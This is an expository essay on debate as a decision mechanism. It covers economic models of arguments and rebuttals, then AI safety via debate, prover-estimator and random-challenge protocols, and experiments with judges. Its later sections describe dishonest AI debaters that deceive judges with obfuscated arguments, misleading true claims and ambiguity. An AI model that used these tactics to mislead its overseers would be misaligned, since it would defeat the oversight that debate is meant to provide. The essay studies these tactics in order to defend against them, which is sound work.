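In the model, each of five facts favours either the proponent, who wants the judge to say yes, or the opponent, who wants him to say no. All 32 combinations are equally likely, and the judge wants to side with whoever has at least three facts. Both debaters know all five. Each can present only facts in their own favour and must prove them, so neither can lie. The judge has time for two arguments, each about one fact. If he had time for three, he could ask the proponent for three favourable facts and never make a mistake.

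| Format | Fewest mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | 4 |
| Both debaters present one fact at the same time | 5, according to Glazer and Rubinstein (but see below) |
| The proponent presents one fact, then the opponent answers with one | 3 |

With one debater, the judge does best to number the facts and require either two from 1, 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5. This is the same as the earlier rule that required two experts of the same gender.

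When both debaters argue at once, neither can tailor an argument to the other's. Glazer and Rubinstein's rule for this format arranges the facts in a circle, and the opponent wins only if his fact is next to the proponent's. Suppose only facts 1 and 2 favour the proponent. The opponent needs to answer fact 1 with fact 5, and fact 2 with fact 3, but he doesn't know which one the proponent will raise. Each debater does best to choose between his two facts by tossing a coin, so the proponent wrongly wins half the time. The wrong debater has an even chance of winning in ten of the 32 states, which makes five mistakes on average.

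Simultaneous arguments still rank last, but the minimum for this format is 4.5 mistakes rather than five. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof gives five because it counts one and a half mistakes, instead of one, for each state in which the wrong debater is sure to win. Under a rule that makes 4.5 mistakes, any fact defeats fact 1, only 3 defeats 2, either 1 or 5 defeats 3, only 1 defeats 4, and either 1 or 2 defeats 5. The wrong debater is sure to win if the proponent's facts are 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 3, 4 and 5, and wins half the time if they are 2 and 4, 2 and 5, or 2, 4 and 5.

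### The best rule for rebuttals

When the opponent speaks second, the judge can make only three mistakes by announcing which answers will defeat each argument:

| The proponent presents | The opponent wins by answering with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

The proponent wins if the opponent gives any other answer.

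Suppose that facts 2, 4 and 5 favour the proponent. If she presents fact 2, the opponent answers with fact 3 and wins. If she presents fact 5, he answers with fact 1 and wins. But if she presents fact 4, he can rebut it only with fact 2 or fact 5, which both favour her, so she wins, and the verdict is correct.

Now suppose that only facts 1 and 3 favour her. The opponent can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and fact 3 with fact 4, so she rightly loses whichever she presents.

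The judge makes mistakes in three states:

- If only facts 1 and 2 favour the proponent, she wrongly wins by presenting fact 1, because the only answer to it is fact 2.
- If only facts 3 and 4 favour her, she wrongly wins by presenting fact 3.
- If facts 1, 3 and 5 favour her, she wrongly loses, because the opponent can answer fact 1 with fact 2, and either of the others with fact 4.

In all three states the facts divide three to two, so the judge is never wrong about a one-sided case.

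Rebuttals help because the judge also learns when the opponent cannot answer. If the opponent fails to rebut fact 4, the judge knows that facts 2, 4 and 5 all favour the proponent, which is a majority even though she has presented only one fact. Blanchenay (2010) writes in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that speaking in turn has the advantage of making it easier for the debater who is right to "corner" the other.

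To see why three mistakes is the minimum, we can treat each opening argument as a bundle of the fact presented and every fact that would defeat it. The proponent wins if she has all the facts in at least one bundle. The bundles in the table are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. A rule has at most five bundles, and the proponent should win in all ten states where she has exactly three facts.

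A bundle with only one fact would let her win wrongly in five states. A bundle of two causes one mistake, when she has just those two facts, but lets her win in three of the ten states. A bundle of three causes no mistakes but lets her win in only one of the ten. This leaves four possibilities:

- With three or more bundles of two, the judge makes at least three mistakes.
- With two bundles of two, she wins in at most six of the ten states through them and three through the other bundles. At least one state is missing, so there are at least three mistakes in total.
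- With one bundle of two, she wins in at most seven of the ten states, so there are at least four mistakes.
- With no bundles of two, she wins in at most five of the ten states, so there are at least five mistakes.

Another rule also makes three mistakes, but all of them favour the proponent, so a judge who particularly wants to avoid wrongly refusing a request would prefer it. Under this rule, 5 defeats 1, 1 defeats 2, 4 defeats 3, either 2 or 5 defeats 4, and either 2 or 3 defeats 5. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered letting the judge decide, after the first argument, which debater should give the second, but this does not reduce the minimum number of mistakes below three.

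### Facts that cannot answer each other

Under the rule in the table, the opponent cannot defeat fact 1 with fact 3, or fact 3 with fact 1. This is surprising, because all the facts carry equal weight and none gives any information about another. If fact 3 cannot defeat fact 1, we would expect fact 1 to defeat fact 3. Glazer and Rubinstein call this expectation the *debate consistency principle*. The rule also violates it for facts 1 and 4 and for facts 3 and 5. Facts 4 and 5, by contrast, defeat each other.

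Every optimal rule for rebuttals violates the principle. By the argument above, such a rule has at least two bundles of two facts, each with one winning answer. The other three bundles contain at most two winning answers each, so there are at most eight winning answers in total. But five facts form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither fact is a winning answer to the other.

The violation makes sense because the opponent's answer also reveals something about the facts he didn't mention. Suppose the proponent presents the lowest-numbered fact that will win, or her lowest-numbered favourable fact if none will. The opponent chooses his answer in the same way. The table shows what the judge can infer after the proponent presents fact 1.

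| The opponent answers with | What the judge infers | Chance that the proponent has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 2 | The proponent had no winning argument | 20% |
| Fact 3 | Fact 2 favours the proponent | 75% |
| Fact 4 or 5 | Facts 2 and 3 favour the proponent | 100% |

Taken literally, each of these exchanges gives one fact to each side and leaves the proponent's chance of being right at 50%. But an opponent who answers with fact 3 shows that he could not answer with fact 2, so the judge is right to side with the proponent. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the same reasoning makes the whole rule credible.

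### Why Manila is a good answer to Bangkok

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge rebuttals by more than their literal content. They described imaginary debates to students at Tel Aviv University and asked which single reply would be most persuasive. Their later expository note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, adds a question about musicians in a band.

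| Argument | Most popular reply | Students who chose it | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education has got worse in Bangkok | It has improved in Manila | 50% of 38 | 25% |
| Education has got worse in Amsterdam | It has improved in Brussels | 78% of 62 | 25% |
| Channel A is better on Tuesdays | Channel B is better on Wednesdays | 69% of 58 | 50% |
| The musician on the far left is good | The one next to him is terrible | About 66% | 50% |

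In the first two debates, the students could also choose Mexico City, Cairo, or whichever of Manila and Brussels was further away. In the third they could choose Thursday, and in the fourth they could choose the musician fourth from the left.

Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that listeners take a distant reply as an admission. If a debater answers Tuesday with Thursday, the audience may conclude that Wednesday also favours channel A. Channel A then leads by two days to one, and if each of the other two days is equally likely to favour either channel, it has a 75% chance of being better on most weekdays. The judge makes the same inference when the opponent answers fact 1 with fact 3.

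The surveys show that many students preferred nearby replies, but not why. They may have assumed that education follows similar trends in neighbouring countries, which would make Manila more relevant to Bangkok. Glazer and Rubinstein added the question about weekdays to rule out this kind of explanation. Even there, students might have chosen Wednesday because it seemed a more direct reply, without thinking about what replying with Thursday would reveal. The students were also asked to choose an argument, not to judge a debate, so their answers do not show whether listeners draw the inference or make fewer mistakes because of it. Glazer and Rubinstein say that the idea needs more experimental research.

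### When the judge cannot announce the rule, or cannot explain it

The best rule is credible, but debaters who have not been told the rule may play a different equilibrium. Glazer and Rubinstein describe one such equilibrium as particularly natural. In it, the proponent presents her lowest-numbered favourable fact, and the opponent answers with the next fact after it that favours him. The judge assumes that any fact a debater skipped favours the other side, and he sides with the proponent if she has at least as many facts as the opponent up to that point.

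This equilibrium produces seven mistakes instead of three. Whenever fact 1 favours the proponent, she presents it and wins, even if it is her only fact. This causes five of the mistakes. She also wins wrongly when only facts 2 and 3 favour her, and loses wrongly when only facts 2, 4 and 5 do.

A judge who announces the rule must be able to explain it, and everyday language may not be precise enough to describe the best table. Glazer and Rubinstein work out in an expository note what happens when the debaters and the judge cannot refer to each fact by name.

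| What the language can express | Best rule for the opponent's answer | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact by name | Use the table of rebuttals | 3 |
| Whether two facts are neighbours in a row | Answer with a neighbour | 5 |
| Whether a fact belongs to a group of three or a group of two | Answer with a fact from the same group | 7 |
| Which of two facts ranks higher | Answer with a higher-ranking fact | 10 |

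The rule about neighbours would favour Wednesday as an answer to Tuesday. The rule about groups would favour Manila as an answer to Bangkok if people grouped the five cities into those in the Far East and the rest. Under the rule about rankings, the proponent wins exactly when the top-ranked fact favours her, so the judge could reach the same verdict by checking that fact and ignoring the debate.

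Limiting the judge to simple language can also reverse the ranking of the formats. If he can refer only to the two groups of cities, a debate with rebuttals leads to at least seven mistakes. But he can use the same words to ask one debater for two cities from the same group, which leads to only four. Hearing a reply is therefore better only if the judge can explain a precise enough rule for evaluating it.

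Glazer and Rubinstein say they are not offering a general theory of debate. Their model has just five facts, and debaters can only present facts in their own favour. If a debater could list several facts without proving them, or concede one to the other side, some two-step debates would produce no mistakes.

### Debates with many possible arguments

Counting mistakes by hand becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Chevaleyre and Maudet's *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates* explores larger versions of the format with one speaker. With 21 facts, a judge who accepts any three favourable ones is wrong almost half the time, because nearly every speaker can find three. If he instead names one fact and asks for that, he is wrong 41% of the time. The paper also tries dividing the facts into seven groups of three and asking for a complete group. Its simulations gave an error rate of 21%,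 but an exact calculation gives 27%. Both rates are lower than the error rate for accepting any three, even though the grouping is arbitrary.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies two debaters who present evidence at the same time. In its main example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually accompanied higher or lower productivity. He asks two economists with opposing views for four historical cases each. One has 32 cases to choose from and the other has eight, but he doesn't know which of them has more. Both can find four, so he learns nothing from the cases they present.

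A judge hearing two economists debate can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference, for instance for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. Heckett and Conitzer generalise this idea by having the judge rank every possible submission at random before the debate. Each economist then presents the highest-ranking submission available to them, and the one whose submission ranks higher wins.

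If each economist submitted a single example, the one with eight examples would win with probability 8/40, or 20%. If each submitted a set of four, the economist with 32 examples would have 35,960 possible sets and the one with eight would have 70, so the weaker side's chance of winning would fall to 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If each economist also knows the other's examples, a more elaborate rule reduces that chance to less than 0.004%.

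These rules are even harder to explain than the table of rebuttals. If the examples could come from any of 200 historical periods, the politician would have to rank about 65 million sets for each economist. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether such a debate has a rule that never produces a wrong verdict.

They also find that a random verdict can help when two debaters argue at once. In one of their examples, a judge who sometimes decides by a coin toss can reduce the chance of a mistake to 5%, compared with at least 5.6% for a judge who never does. When a single speaker selects the evidence, however, a coin toss never improves on the best deterministic rule.

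### Who should speak first in a trial

In common-law trials, the defence presents its evidence after the prosecution. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, ask who benefits from this order if both sides can call the same witnesses, as many as they like, and witnesses cannot lie. In their model, the judge draws the best inference he can from what he hears, without committing to a rule in advance.

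The order of arguments and rebuttals can affect the verdict only when the available witnesses cannot always prove guilt or innocence. The following four kinds of case illustrate this, with probabilities chosen to fit an example by D'Agostino and Seidmann. Suppose that convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad.

| Defendant | Probability | Available witnesses |
|---|---|---|
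| Innocent | 10% | A |
| Innocent | 35% | B |
| Innocent | 35% | A and B |
| Guilty | 20% | A, B and C, who proves guilt |

Suppose the defence goes first. In one equilibrium, a guilty defendant calls only A, and the prosecution adds nothing. A judge who hears only A knows that the defendant is twice as likely to be guilty as innocent, so he convicts, even though some of these defendants are innocent and have no other witness. A guilty defendant would gain nothing by also calling B, because the prosecution would then call C.

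The prosecution cannot hold C back in this way if it goes first. If it called only A against a guilty defendant, the defence would add B. The case would then look like that of an innocent defendant with both witnesses, and the judge would acquit. The prosecution therefore has to call C at the start, and the judge makes no mistakes.

Going second is valuable here because it lets a litigant hold back evidence and use it only if necessary. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that litigants may prefer to go second but never prefer to go first. They say a litigant prefers one order if no equilibrium under it is worse for the litigant than any equilibrium under the other order, and some are better. The judge may also prefer a particular order, but only when both litigants prefer to go second. In the example, the judge wants the prosecution to go first.

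The common-law order, in which the defence goes second, can help defendants even if hearing the defence last does not sway judges. In Italian criminal trials, the defence can suggest the order. D'Agostino and Seidmann show that choosing the order after seeing the evidence is never better for the defendant than always going second, because the judge may draw conclusions from the choice.

The conclusion that litigants never prefer to go first depends on both sides having access to the same witnesses. It may not hold if one side has witnesses that the other cannot call.

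### Competing for the judge's attention

In these models, the judge decides how many arguments each side may present. In *When do simple policies win?* (Levy and Razin, 2012), the debaters instead bid for slots of the judge's time, and both forfeit their bids whether or not they win. A bid might represent the effort of preparing an argument or the cost of an advertisement.

Blanchenay describes an early version in which the judge has two slots. A simple proposal takes one slot to explain and a complex one takes two, so the complex side has to win both. If the debaters bid for one slot at a time, the simple side always wins. If the complex side won the first slot, both sides would bid so much for the second that neither could expect a profit, so the complex side has no reason to pay for the first. If the debaters bid for both slots at once, the simple side wins only three-quarters of the time.

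In this model, taking turns can favour a position because it is quick to explain, whatever its merits. The model does not treat either proposal as right or wrong, so it does not show which format leads to better decisions. The result assumes that each debater would rather see the other's proposal adopted than have the judge choose neither. If the debater with the complex proposal preferred neither, they would have a reason to fight for the second slot when nobody has won the first, because winning that slot would keep the simple proposal out.

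If the judge has more than three slots and is very likely to prefer the complex proposal once he understands both, the advantage reverses and the complex side wins more often than the simple one. The complex side also does better when the debaters bid for one slot at a time than when they bid for all the slots at once.

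## Debates in which the judge inspects one disputed claim

In the debates with five facts, neither side could claim anything without proving it, and even the best rule for rebuttals gave the wrong result in three of the 32 possible cases. Glazer and Rubinstein point out in *Debates and Decisions* that the judge can avoid every mistake if the proponent may make claims she does not prove. The proponent lists three facts that she says favour her, and the opponent wins if and only if he proves that one of them favours him.

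If at least three facts favour the proponent, she lists three of them, and the opponent cannot disprove any. If at most two do, any list of three includes a fact that favours the opponent, so he disproves her claim about that fact and wins. The verdict is right in all 32 states, and the judge never has to check more than one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein set this format aside because they wanted to study how arguments and counterarguments are related.

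Without an opponent, the judge could ask a lone speaker for the same list and check one of the three facts at random. A speaker with two favourable facts would add a false one and pass two-thirds of the time. A speaker with one favourable fact would pass a third of the time. There are ten states of the first kind and five of the second, so the judge would make

10 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 25/3

mistakes on average, or about 8.3 in 32.

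No other rule with a single check does better. Take a speaker with exactly three favourable facts, and let r be the chance that the judge refuses her when she sends her best message. Three undeserving types have two of her favourable facts and no others. Whichever fact the judge checks, at least two of these types match her on it, so their chances of acceptance add up to at least 2(1 − r). Three more types have just one of her favourable facts, and at least one of them matches her, so their chances add up to at least 1 − r. Let A, B and C be the expected mistakes about types with three, two and one favourable facts. Adding the inequalities for all ten types with exactly three gives

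2A + 3B ≥ 20 and A + 6C ≥ 10,

so A + B + C is at least 25/3 + A/6.

The judge inspects one fact whether or not there is an opponent, but an opponent who knows where the lie is can prevent mistakes by telling the judge which fact to check. The proof of the L-principle relies on the judge treating two speakers alike if they send the same message, and the opponent's advice lets the judge treat them differently. In the two-jobs example, GB and BG can both claim two good jobs, and an employer working alone errs at least one time in four. A rival who knows the truth would tell the employer to call the second former employer about GB and the first about BG, and the employer would make no mistakes.

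### Conceding a fact instead of lying

Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate without mistakes in which nobody can lie. The proponent either proves that a fact favours her or concedes one that favours the opponent. With the facts arranged in a circle, so that 1 follows 5, the opponent wins in these cases:

- if she argues fact i, he must prove that i + 1 or i + 2 favours him;
- if she concedes fact i, he must prove that i − 1, i + 1 or i + 2 favours him.

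Each opening stands for a set of three facts. Arguing fact 1 stands for facts 1, 2 and 3, while conceding fact 1 stands for facts 5, 2 and 3. The ten possible openings cover all ten ways to choose three facts out of five, so a proponent with exactly three favourable facts can always find the opening that stands for them. If she has more than three, at least three are in a row, and she can argue the first of these. If she has fewer than three, every opening stands for at least one fact that the opponent can prove favours him.

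Without concessions, the debater has only five possible opening moves, too few to cover all ten possible three-fact majorities. Conceding a fact helps her because it shows the judge which other facts she is claiming, but only if everyone knows the code that links concessions to claims.

### What can go wrong with a single inspection

A single inspection is enough if the claim splits into parts, a false claim always has a false part, the opponent can find that part and wants to expose it, and the judge can determine whether that part is true. The table shows what happens in the five-fact debate when one of the last three conditions fails.

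| What goes wrong | Expected mistakes in 32 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The opponent does not know the facts and challenges one at random | 8.3 |
| The opponent has taken a bribe to stay silent | 16 |
| The judge misreads the disputed fact one time in ten | 3.2 |

An ignorant opponent is no better than a random check, and a bribed one is worse, because he lets every undeserving proponent win. If the judge suspects that the opponent takes bribes more than about 52% of the time, the judge should ignore him and check a fact at random. When the judge can misread a fact, the opponent should always challenge something, even if the whole list is true, since he loses nothing by trying. If some facts are easier to misread than others, he will challenge one of those.

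A debater can use only true statements to argue for a false conclusion. A prosecutor might argue that an innocent suspect is guilty by truthfully saying that he was in town, owned a knife and disliked the victim. An opponent who can dispute only those three facts will lose. He also needs to be able to dispute whether they prove guilt, and the judge must be able to settle that question.

Long lists are risky for an honest proponent who is not certain of her facts. If she has to list 50 facts and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about 39% of the time. An opponent who can find the error will then win, even if the proponent's overall claim is true.

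### Narrowing a dispute step by step

AI researchers have used the same idea to help people judge answers they could not check themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to debate a question before a human judge, rewarding the winner at the loser's expense. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that in such a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

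If the disputed part is still too big for the judge to check, the proponent has to split it again. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a proponent who claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

| Disputed claim | How the proponent splits it | What the opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 3 from 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12, and 1 from 13 to 16 | 2 from 9 to 12 |
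| 2 primes from 9 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10, and 1 from 11 to 12 | 1 from 9 to 10 |
| 1 prime from 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, and 10 is not | 9 is prime |

The judge only has to confirm that the parts add up at each step and that 9 is not prime. With about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 steps instead of four, but he would still test only one number.

Irving and colleagues prove that debates can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs only a reasonable amount of computing time, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

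Under similar assumptions, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe a debate in which the proponent writes out every step of a computation and the opponent points to one wrong step. If each step combines two earlier values, the judge reads the location of the disputed step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps. They also show that choosing at random what to read does not help the judge in the cases of most interest, whereas a judge facing a lone speaker has to choose at random because nobody tells him where to look.

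The threat of inspection may be enough to let a judge accept a claim without checking it. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player says a pixel is green and the other does not reveal it, the judge can accept the claim, because the other player could have won by exposing a lie. They report that the honest player usually won in informal trials.

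### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The programs had to show each pixel's true value, but they could choose which pixels to reveal.

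| Pixels the judge saw | Random pixels | Debate, false answer not fixed | Debate, both answers announced first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% correct | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% correct | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar announce its answer at the start accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement over random pixels in four-pixel debates, and about half in six-pixel debates. The honest program could then look for pixels that ruled out that digit. This was a hard test for the honest program, because Irving and colleagues counted a win for the liar if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge. Speaking second was an advantage here too. In six-pixel debates with announced answers, the honest program won 90.4% of the time when the liar went first and 87.4% when the honest program went first.

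The experiment shows that choosing evidence competitively can help a weak judge. It did not test narrowing disputes, because the judge looked at all the revealed pixels and had no arguments to follow.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a similar game mathematically. The judge can verify one fact per debate, and the paper assumes that this is enough to prevent lies, since an opponent could expose any lie and the judge could punish it. The debaters therefore take turns revealing true facts, and the judge updates his beliefs without considering why they chose those facts.

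This kind of debate can fail even when nobody lies. If an answer is correct only when eleven facts are all true, and each debater can reveal only ten, the honest side cannot prove its case. If the question is whether the number of true facts is odd or even, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false, the judge learns nothing about the answer until he has seen all of them. A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising unlikely problems that the other side has to address.

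Debate would solve the problem with eleven facts if the proponent could claim all eleven at once and the opponent had to find a false one. Kovařík and Carey similarly suggest improving debate by letting debaters make broad claims and holding them to what they have said.

### When neither side can find the flaw

The opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. They found it by having people debate physics questions before human judges, with one debater defending a wrong answer.

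Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is known to be a product of smaller ones, although nobody knows which. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. An honest opponent can use a quick test to show that factors exist, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But to say which claim is false, he would have to learn something about where the factors lie, and doing this repeatedly would amount to finding them. The judge therefore sees one debater defending an argument and another saying only that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

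Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard. They were more worried about the physics debates, where false arguments looked much like true ones. In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a plausible claim that would support the wrong answer but has about an even chance of being false. After enough of these, several of the claims are probably false, but the debater does not know which.

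An opponent who can't identify the flawed step can choose one at random. If one step in a thousand is wrong, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. By the deterrence formula for audits, the penalty for a detected flaw would then have to be 999 times the gain from winning to deter a dishonest debater. But an honest debater who made a single mistake would risk the same penalty.

Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to prevent several simpler tricks. To stop a debater from making true claims with a misleading implication, they let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer. A debater could also exploit ambiguity, for example by claiming that there are three primes "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", counting 5 both times to reach a total of five instead of four. They addressed this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and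 letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is in dispute, so it cannot adjust its meaning accordingly. None of these changes solves the problem of hidden flaws. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

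An AI system cannot always write out its whole argument for a judge to inspect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can check may be far too long for the system to produce, even if its own reasoning was short. Many protocols therefore follow only one path through the argument.

### Estimating the parts instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a debate in which the opponent does not have to locate the flaw. They call the proponent the *prover* and the opponent the *estimator*. Each round has three steps:

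1. The prover splits the current claim into parts.
2. The estimator says how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover chooses one part to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

The next round splits the chosen part, and a human judges the last part. The prover gains when it correctly identifies the direction of an error in the estimates, and gains more when the error is larger.

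Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. An opponent who had to point to the false part would succeed one time in ten. The estimator can instead give probabilities, saying that exactly one part is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part to dispute, that part is probably true, and the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 percentage point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding flaws that it cannot find.

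Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. How much more depends heavily on the number of parts in each claim. With q parts, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

The result requires that an honest prover can answer every question that comes up when it splits its claims, and that the human judgment at the end is right. The guarantee against dishonesty is an average over many questions, so the debate may still fail on a particular one. The estimator is also chosen to do well against a given prover strategy, and the result does not provide a single estimator that does well against every prover.

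The argument must also be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts cannot create a large doubt about its conclusion. The number ρ measures how much doubt can grow. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all ten of its parts has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

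An honest prover needs a stable argument to win, but the estimator can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. The protocol therefore makes the judge reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. For example, a correct mathematical proof could lose if it is long and every step is essential. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the error.

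### Choosing the disputed part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The proponent splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, and the debate continues on that part until a person can judge it.

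Suppose the proponent says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support her conclusion. If most papers actually do not, at least a quarter of those she counted must be wrong, so checking one of them at random would find an error at least one time in four. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single error could reverse the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. The opponent can object that such a claim is too fragile, and the proponent then loses even if her claim is true.

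For other arguments, the opponent uses a linear program to find the best odds. He gives each part a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every group of parts that would reverse the conclusion if the proponent were wrong about all of them, and the total over all parts, ρ, must be as small as possible. He then picks each part with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the parts she is wrong about form such a group, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate. In the debate with five facts, each of the three listed facts gets a weight of 1, and the opponent catches a lie at least one time in three, as a random check does.

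The opponent can therefore use this method without knowing which parts are false, as long as he understands how the argument fits together. However, the judge may need many debates to catch a lie. If the parts must also be split, giving the debate d levels, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and 191 independent debates would expose a lie at least 95% of the time. Each debate needs only one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take almost a million judgments if every claim rested on 99 papers or other parts.

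Li and colleagues prove that an honest proponent with a sufficiently stable argument always wins against any opponent. Their guarantee against lies holds for every question and every dishonest strategy, so it is stronger than the guarantee in prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average.

They also show that no protocol can do much better if the judge's helpers can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. With ρ = 4 at each of three levels and separate questions at the end, any method that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 58 judgments. This limit doesn't apply to the list-and-challenge debate, because the opponent already knows the answers.

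### Similar ideas with separate origins

Irving and colleagues cite none of the economic models of persuasion. They developed their proposal from computational complexity, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Kovařík and Carey's judge closely resembles Glazer and Rubinstein's, but they cite a game theory textbook that Rubinstein co-wrote and not his papers with Glazer on debate. The papers on prover-estimator debate and its successor trace their ideas to earlier work on complexity, including a 1981 paper by Chandra and colleagues.

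*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is more closely connected to economics, since it cites work by Bergemann and colleagues on mechanism design for AI systems. It points out that debaters can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information they should have kept private, a problem that can exist even when the mistake probability is low.

Economists also considered the power to refute a rival's claim before AI researchers did. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a 1995 model by Lipman and Seppi in which debaters can make claims and present evidence against each other's claims. The judge may need only a little evidence to believe a claim that no one refutes. The main difference is that economists usually assume the debaters already know the relevant facts, whereas AI researchers also ask how much computation it takes to find a flaw.

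### Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

Several experiments have tested debate with judges who cannot read the text in dispute. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design, in which debaters answer a question about a story and can show the judge verified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The judge can trust the quotations but still has to work out what they imply, which is harder than checking a single fact.

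Early results conflicted. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not make judges more accurate, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that it did, using questions from the same collection. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed the difference to their longer debates and to their judges, who could ask questions but could not read any of the story.

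More recent evidence suggests that the benefit depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that accuracy was 51% before consultancy and 49% afterwards. In one comparison of AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been due to chance.

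*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers the case where a person has only one AI system to consult. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, however persuasive the system's arguments are. The guarantee depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and both rates have to be estimated for each use. Unlike in a debate, no opponent points out flaws, so the checks have to be good enough to find them.
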